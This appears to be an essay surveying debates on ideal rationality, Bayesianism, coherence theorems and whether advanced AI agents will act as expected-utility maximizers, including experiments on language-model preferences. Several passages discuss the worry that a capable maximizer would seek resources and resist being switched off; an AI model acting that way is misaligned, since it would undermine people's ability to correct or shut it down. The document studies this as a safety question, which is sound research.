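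In logical induction, probabilities are prices in a market where simple programs trade bets on logical statements. A program earns money by moving a price toward the right answer before the others do. For example, a program that knows roughly how common primes are will profit until the prices reflect this. The standard is that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices become coherent in the limit, but most of the theory is about how they behave before then.

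Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that fully meets the standard, so a computable reasoner can obey this law. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and nostalgebraist didn't think logical induction solved his problem.

Demski saw the same pattern in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but many games have several equilibria, and two drivers can't work out from rationality alone which side of the road to pick. Research on how players learn has been more informative. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that players who make calibrated forecasts of one another will converge on a related kind of equilibrium. Demski thought that if no realistic way of learning led to an equilibrium, we should doubt that the equilibrium was rational.

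He also gave a counterexample, the complete class theorems, which start from agents who take every improvement that involves no trade-off and end with probabilities and expected utility. Here we can't follow the same pattern by forgetting about probabilities and just looking for such improvements. They are rare, and most decisions involve trade-offs, for which we need probabilities, so the ideal has remained central.

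Demski took computer science as a model. There, a sorting algorithm is called optimal if its running time grows no faster than necessary as the list gets longer, and several widely used algorithms are optimal in this sense.

### Changing your mind without Bayes' rule

A month later, in *Radical Probabilism*, Demski explained the new law through the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had reached a similar view decades earlier. Jeffrey agreed that a rational person's probabilities must be coherent at any one time. He denied that every rational change of mind is a Bayesian update. For one thing, Bayes' rule requires you to become certain of the evidence. If you see a cloth in dim light and end up 80% confident that it is red, there may be nothing you are certain of that explains the 80%. Jeffrey's rule for such cases is to average the two updates you might have made:

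new P(A) = 0.8 × P(A if red) + 0.2 × P(A if not red)

If a red cloth is 90% likely to be your scarf and any other cloth 10% likely, you should now be 74% confident that it is your scarf.

Jeffrey went further and allowed changes of mind that follow no rule known in advance. According to a well-known argument, a bookie can exploit anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule. But the bookie has to know how you will update. If you don't know yourself, perhaps because you haven't finished thinking, a bookie who does has inside information, and losing to them doesn't make you irrational.

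Some constraints remain. Your probability today must equal the average of what you expect it to be later, so if you think it is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.5, it should be 0.7 now. If the things you call 80% likely keep happening 90% of the time, you should eventually notice and adjust, even without a hypothesis to explain it. Your probability for a statement must also eventually settle. If it kept crossing the same two levels forever, a bookie could profit by selling you a bet each time it was high and buying the bet back each time it was low.

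Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that last property. Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 2/3 of the time or 1/3 of the time, and starts them at even odds. Each head is twice as probable under the first hypothesis, so it doubles the odds, and each tail halves them. Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters:

| Heads minus tails | Odds for "2/3 heads" | Probability |
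|---|---|---|
| −7 | 1 : 128 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 : 1 | 89% |
| 7 | 128 : 1 | 99.2% |

With a fair coin, this difference is a random walk, which is certain to keep returning to zero. So the Bayesian never settles on either hypothesis, and most of the time is nearly certain of one of them, though both are false. After 10,000 flips, there is about a 94% chance that the Bayesian will be more than 99% sure of one of the two. Under the logarithmic score from Yudkowsky's argument, someone who ignored the data and always gave heads a 50% chance would score −0.693 per flip. The Bayesian, when nearly certain, averages about −0.752.

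The obvious answer is to add "the coin is fair" to the list. More generally, a Bayesian can assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis space. Demski replied that the real world is too big to fit in anyone's hypothesis space. For example, two reasoners playing rock-paper-scissors can't each perfectly predict the other. A weaker assumption is that one of the available hypotheses is at least the best of them, but this can also fail, as it does with the coin. Even a prior that covers every possible bias will fail if the coin gives 5 heads, then 25 tails, then 125 heads, with each run five times as long as the last, because the share of heads will swing between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever. A Bayesian can patch the prior again, but Demski wasn't sure whether patches could keep up with new counterexamples.

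None of this contradicts Yudkowsky's law, which covers only what follows from the reasoner's own beliefs. The Bayesian in the example is sure the coin is biased and so expects to settle down soon.

In *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021), Demski argued that a Bayesian may not want to stay one. You can believe that someone knows more than you without knowing what they believe, even though any other prior you could specify has a worse expected score by your own probabilities. Suppose you give a large number a 10% chance of being prime. Your expected logarithmic score is −0.325, and you know that a program for testing primes would score zero, the best possible. By your own standard, you should replace your belief with whatever the program outputs, though you will have observed nothing about the outside world.

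A Bayesian could treat the program's output as an observation and update on it. But that requires a prior that gives false arithmetic some probability, and the chain of ten statements showed that a sensible one is hard to choose. Demski suspected that people overlook such problems because popular summaries of the theorems mention "some technical assumptions", which readers then forget about.

Demski was proposing a better law, not a toolbox. His conditions apply to every reasoner, and he defended them with the same kind of betting argument that Bayesians use. He called radical probabilism "Bayesian in the most important sense", because its probabilities are still personal degrees of belief. Yudkowsky had allowed for something similar. If a hypothesis starts at a quadrillion to one against and the evidence favors it by a billion to one, Bayes' rule still leaves it at a million to one against,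 but Yudkowsky wrote that he might instead decide his original odds had been wrong.

### Statements or models

Ngo made a deeper objection in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). He divided Bayesianism into five claims and sorted its rivals by which claim they reject. Logical induction doesn't require coherence at every moment, and radical probabilism doesn't require Bayes' rule. Ngo rejected the first claim, that ideal reasoning deals in statements that are each true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and "every point on a sphere is equally far from the center" is exactly true. But because the Earth has mountains, it is absurd to conclude that every point on its surface is equally far from the center. Ngo thought we should judge whole models by how close they are to the truth and what they are good for. The spherical model, for example, works well for astronomy but badly for deciding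 where to ski.

He added that Bayesianism offers almost nothing on how to build models, which is most of the work in science. One bit of evidence halves the possibilities, so if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit on how to unite quantum theory with gravity, physicists would have united them long ago.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that a Bayesian can treat the meaning of a vague sentence as one more unknown, even if no amount of data will settle it. Ngo later answered that vagueness doesn't obey the laws of probability. He argued that if "the Earth is a sphere" gets 0.8, then anything it implies must get at least 0.8, including the claim about equal distances. This seems hasty, because someone who gives the sentence 0.8 presumably takes "sphere" to mean roughly round, and the claim about equal distances doesn't follow from that reading. Wentworth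 did agree that Bayesianism in itself offers little guidance on how to work out such meanings, and thought only that it doesn't hinder the effort.

Ngo ended by treating Bayesianism as a special case that applies when we already have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is completely true. Since that case has such a good formal theory, he hoped that someone could find one for the general case, with a definition of degrees of truth. So he was looking for a law too. The 2017 essay included a similar request, for a way to measure how good a tool is other than by how Bayesian it is. But Ngo admitted that he couldn't yet define what it means for one model to be truer than another.

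## 2018 to 2026: do the laws describe advanced AI agents?

Yudkowsky wanted to predict how an AI much smarter than its designers would behave, at a time when nobody had one to examine. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he argued that an agent that doesn't act as though it were maximizing expected utility will sometimes needlessly give up things it wants. A sufficiently capable AI would presumably stop doing that, so its behavior should look like expected-utility maximization, whatever is going on inside it.

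*Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* presents it as a fact rather than an ideal that any incoherent behavior corresponds to some dominated strategy, whether or not the agent minds. If this is true, it matters for safety. Having more resources and staying switched on both help with almost any goal, so people expect a capable maximizer to seek resources and resist being switched off.

### Money pumps and theorems

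The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers chocolate to an apple, bread to chocolate, and an apple to bread, and will pay five cents for any trade it likes. It starts with an apple and $9. You sell it chocolate for the apple and five cents, then bread for the chocolate and five cents, then its own apple back for the bread and five cents. Each round costs it 15 cents, so after 60 rounds it has its original apple but has lost the $9, which it could have kept by not trading.

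This is a good reason to avoid circular preferences, at least for an agent that values money. Maximizing expected utility requires much more than avoiding circular preferences, and people usually cite theorems to justify the additional requirements.

The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It is about lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it assumes four things about an agent's preferences:

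- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both lotteries. The same goes for any other percentage.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed.

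An agent meets all four conditions if and only if someone can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's choices. Someone who would rather win $10 if it rains than $10 if it doesn't presumably thinks rain is more likely than not, and Savage's axioms ensure that all such inferences are consistent with one another.

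The complete class theorem is the only one of the three that mentions dominated strategies. Demski explained it in *Complete Class*, which he published six weeks after Yudkowsky's post. In his example there are two possible worlds, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in:

| Policy | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on world 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gamble on world 2 | 1 | 10 |
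| Play safe | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a coin to choose a gamble | 5.5 on average | 5.5 on average |

Neither gamble beats playing safe in both worlds, but the coin toss does. No prior would lead a Bayesian to play safe, because whatever the odds, one of the gambles has an expected payoff of at least 5.5. More generally, the theorem shows that with finitely many worlds and actions, every policy that isn't dominated is the best one under some prior.

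In the geometric proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in each world. Mixing policies at random fills in the space between the points, and the undominated policies lie along the upper edge. A straight line that touches the edge at a policy gives a prior for which that policy is best. Here the edge runs from (10, 1) to (1, 10), so the prior for the coin toss is 50:50.

A commenter on the 2018 post told Yudkowsky that Savage's theorem was the one he was looking for, because it derives probability and utility together without assuming either. Yudkowsky replied that Savage's theorem would convince only people who already think preferences should rank every pair of options, while coherence theorems are for anyone who would rather have more apples. The commenter couldn't make sense of this, because wanting more apples already ranks every possible number of apples, and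 the complete class theorem seemed to start with both probabilities and something very like utilities.

The commenter was right about the standard version, which takes the payoffs as given and derives only the prior. Demski agreed that a foundation for probability shouldn't assume any probabilities, and sketched some fixes. For example, a faulty thermometer can be part of the description of a world, so that observations no longer need probabilities of their own. But he still had to assume that the agent ranks the outcomes within each world.

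He preferred the complete class theorem because it shows that the agent could follow a policy that is better whichever world it is in. That seems a better reason to change than a money pump, which depends on a swindler who may not exist.

### Any behavior maximizes something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that every possible behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the history of the universe containing its exact series of twitches and 0 to every other history. The money pump has a similar problem. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an essay from April 2026, suggests replacing the three goods with cities. Someone who pays to go from Paris to Rome to Berlin and back to Paris may just like traveling.

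So an AI that maximizes some utility function doesn't necessarily have goals in the ordinary sense. Shah later made the same point another way. If an AI could predict everything, he argued, it would have no use for lotteries, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would imply little more than that its choices were transitive. He thought it would be very odd if the case for an AI catastrophe followed from transitivity. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complex than Shah had made it out to be.

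One critic replied that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. Developers train AI systems by grading their results, and strategies that run in circles get bad grades. Training would therefore remove an overwhelming desire to trade apples for chocolate forever. Someone else answered that this was a good argument, but that it had to come before the theorems, because you first need a reason to think that an AI will care about outcomes. The way people train it may well be one. Shah would not object, since he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI and denies only that the theorems show it.

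In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepted that the theorems don't prove that advanced AI must be coherent or have goals, but she thought they suggest some pressure in that direction on any agent that already has goals. Suppose an AI assistant pays $50 to save an hour in the morning, then spends an extra hour in the afternoon to save $20. Doing neither would have left it with the same amount of time and $30 more. An assistant that notices this has a reason to settle on one price for an hour.

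This seems right, but we can't tell from the theorems how strong the pressure is. An AI that loses a few cents a week may never fix the problem, especially if working out a fix would cost more than it loses.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) made a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He wrote that for about fifteen years, people in AI safety had claimed that certain theorems prove an agent must either be representable as maximizing expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. He checked the theorems usually cited and found none that proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete.

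Completeness requires more than that an agent choose something. It rules out one of the two ways an agent can lack a preference. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But if you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may still be unable to decide when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap.

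A gap in your preferences seems to let a swindler take your money. You have the egg and a dollar, and somebody offers you the album for both. You have no preference, so you might accept. Then they offer you only the egg for the album. Again you have no preference and might accept. If you make both trades, you end up with the egg but without the dollar.

Thornley's solution is never to choose an option if you earlier turned down one you prefer to it. If you turned down the egg with the dollar, you also refuse the egg without it and keep the album. This policy never requires you to act against a preference; in this case, you didn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley showed that an agent following the policy is safe from every money pump for completeness, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can plan ahead. He argued that an agent without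 this knowledge or ability may lose money, but not necessarily because of its preferences.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a rock also avoids dominated strategies, because it has no preferences about anything. He wanted an example of something powerful that steers the future, isn't dominated, and can't be viewed as Bayesian. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all its options, so its preferences are complete. He told Yudkowsky to imagine an agent as powerful as he liked, but with a gap in its preferences. Yudkowsky asked what this agent would do.

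The question was fair, because the difference can be hard to see from outside. Someone who watched you take the album and keep it would probably conclude that you liked it best. Another commenter thought that such an agent was only very slightly different from a maximizer. Thornley agreed about an agent with one gap, but said that an agent with many might behave quite differently. He also granted that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it very well, may end up with something close to a maximizer. But he denied that the threat of money pumps would later turn an agent with gaps into a maximizer.

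Shah agreed that the theorems don't rule out gaps in an agent's preferences, but thought the claim "there are no coherence theorems" depended on an odd definition of "coherence theorem". In the comments he proved a small one, roughly that an agent who can't be money-pumped can't have preferences that go in circles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that expected utility requires more than non-circular preferences.

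Gaps may also be useful for safety. An agent that ranks every outcome will usually care whether people switch it off, and may use resources to influence that decision. An agent with a gap between being on and being off may not try to influence the decision.

The 2026 essay offers a new theorem that does not rely on money pumps. It assumes that an agent's choice depends only on the lotteries in front of it, and that an agent that has to pick a successor, without knowing what situation the successor will face, will pick one that would act as the agent itself would. The theorem shows that only expected-utility maximizers meet both conditions.

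An agent can fail if it always chooses the option whose expected value is closest to 12. Suppose its successor has a 50% chance of facing a choice between 12 and 20, and a 50% chance of getting 0 whatever it does. The agent itself would take the 12 if it faced that choice. But appointing a successor that would take the 12 has an expected value of 6, while appointing one that would take the 20 has an expected value of 10. Since 10 is closer to 12, the agent appoints the successor that would take the 20, even though it would take the 12 itself.

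This is a better reason for a capable AI to be a maximizer than the threat of a swindler, since such an AI may well modify or replace itself. But the theorem covers only agents whose choices ignore the past, so it doesn't apply to Thornley's agent, whose policy depends on what it turned down earlier.

### Momentum or fitness

A sound theorem might still be useless for predicting AI if real minds are too messy for it to explain much of what they do. Ngo raised this worry in a September 2018 essay about a mindset he called realism about rationality. People with this mindset expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, and an ideal way to make decisions. Ngo asked whether rationality is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for both a planet and a tennis ball. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write an equation that calculates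 it from an organism's traits, because it depends on the entire organism and its environment. Ngo thought the realists were treating rationality too much like momentum.

Demski surprised some people by agreeing that rationality is more like fitness, but he didn't think this mattered much. Biologists can't calculate the fitness of a badger, but they have a theory of evolution and have used the idea of fitness to build further theories, such as the one that explains why animals help their relatives. Demski wanted a theory like that for agents.

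One commenter, who had taken law-thinking as a sign that Demski's colleagues were realists, doubted that such a theory would help anyone build safe AI. The commenter argued that engineers can build on a theory when its predictions are extremely precise. GPS wouldn't work without relativity, but it is hard to name anything in daily life that depends on a mathematical understanding of fitness. The commenter also argued that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one. Demski replied that fitness would matter a great deal to anyone who sent life to another planet and came back in a million years. He also thought that confidence in a system's security comes from an argument with few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and doesn't require precise predictions.

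This is a reasonable defense of the research, but such a theory would be much less exact than the Carnot limit. Demski was also pessimistic about finishing the theory in time to affect real AI systems, but he worked on it because he thought the chances without it were even worse.

Another commenter defended the realists with a story about astronomy. In it, one group said that planets must move in circles because circles are simple, while a second said that nature is too complicated for any rule to fit exactly. The first group was wrong about the circles, but the people who eventually worked out the orbits came from its tradition. Ngo answered that planets are an easy case. If the two groups were sociologists studying happiness, or investors trying to pick startups, he would expect the second to make more progress.

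In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of long written conversations. Yudkowsky's early work had concentrated on AI that repeatedly improves itself, but the big advances had come from deep learning. Ngo took this as a warning that powerful abstractions apply less well in the real world. He suspected the same might be true of consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their outcomes.

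Yudkowsky said that he had been right about self-improvement but that something else had happened first. He argued that if a startup fails because it can't hire programmers, its theory of how to serve a million users may still be correct. Ngo replied that anyone who uses the theory to make a forecast also assumes that nothing else will get in the way, and that if this assumption is false, the forecast is too. Yudkowsky accepted this.

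They also disagreed about whether people are consequentialists. Ngo mentioned the instinct not to kill, which people don't experience as a means to a goal. Yudkowsky thought this only showed how poorly people understand the structure of their own minds. "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple," he wrote, and simple patterns carry over to new situations. When Ngo asked whether the successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility, Yudkowsky said the Apollo program was much deeper evidence, because brains that evolved for life on the savanna had got people to the moon.

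The moon landings show that a mind can pursue a distant goal in a place that nothing prepared it for, which may be what matters for AI safety. But they are weak evidence for expected utility in particular, because NASA probably reached the moon despite having incomplete preferences about many things.

Ngo later said he had come to endorse something close to the realism he had criticized, which fits with his hope in 2024 for a general theory of reasoning.

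### Testing AI models

By 2025 researchers could test real AI systems for coherence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models pairs of outcomes described in words, asked which one they preferred, and fitted a utility to each outcome. More capable models gave answers that fitted a single set of utilities better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also tended to value a lottery at close to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, as expected utility requires.

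This is roughly what we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, but it doesn't show that his explanation is right. The models weren't losing money when their preferences were inconsistent. They may have become more consistent because they understood the questions better, or because they had learned a consistent set of opinions from human writing. What a model says it prefers may also differ from what it does during a long task.

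The models also had to answer A or B, so a preferential gap would look much like indifference. Thornley's example of the egg and album suggests a way to tell them apart, which is to add a small bonus to one of two outcomes that a model chooses about equally often. An indifferent model should then choose the improved outcome nearly every time. If the model still chooses each about half the time, it probably has a gap.
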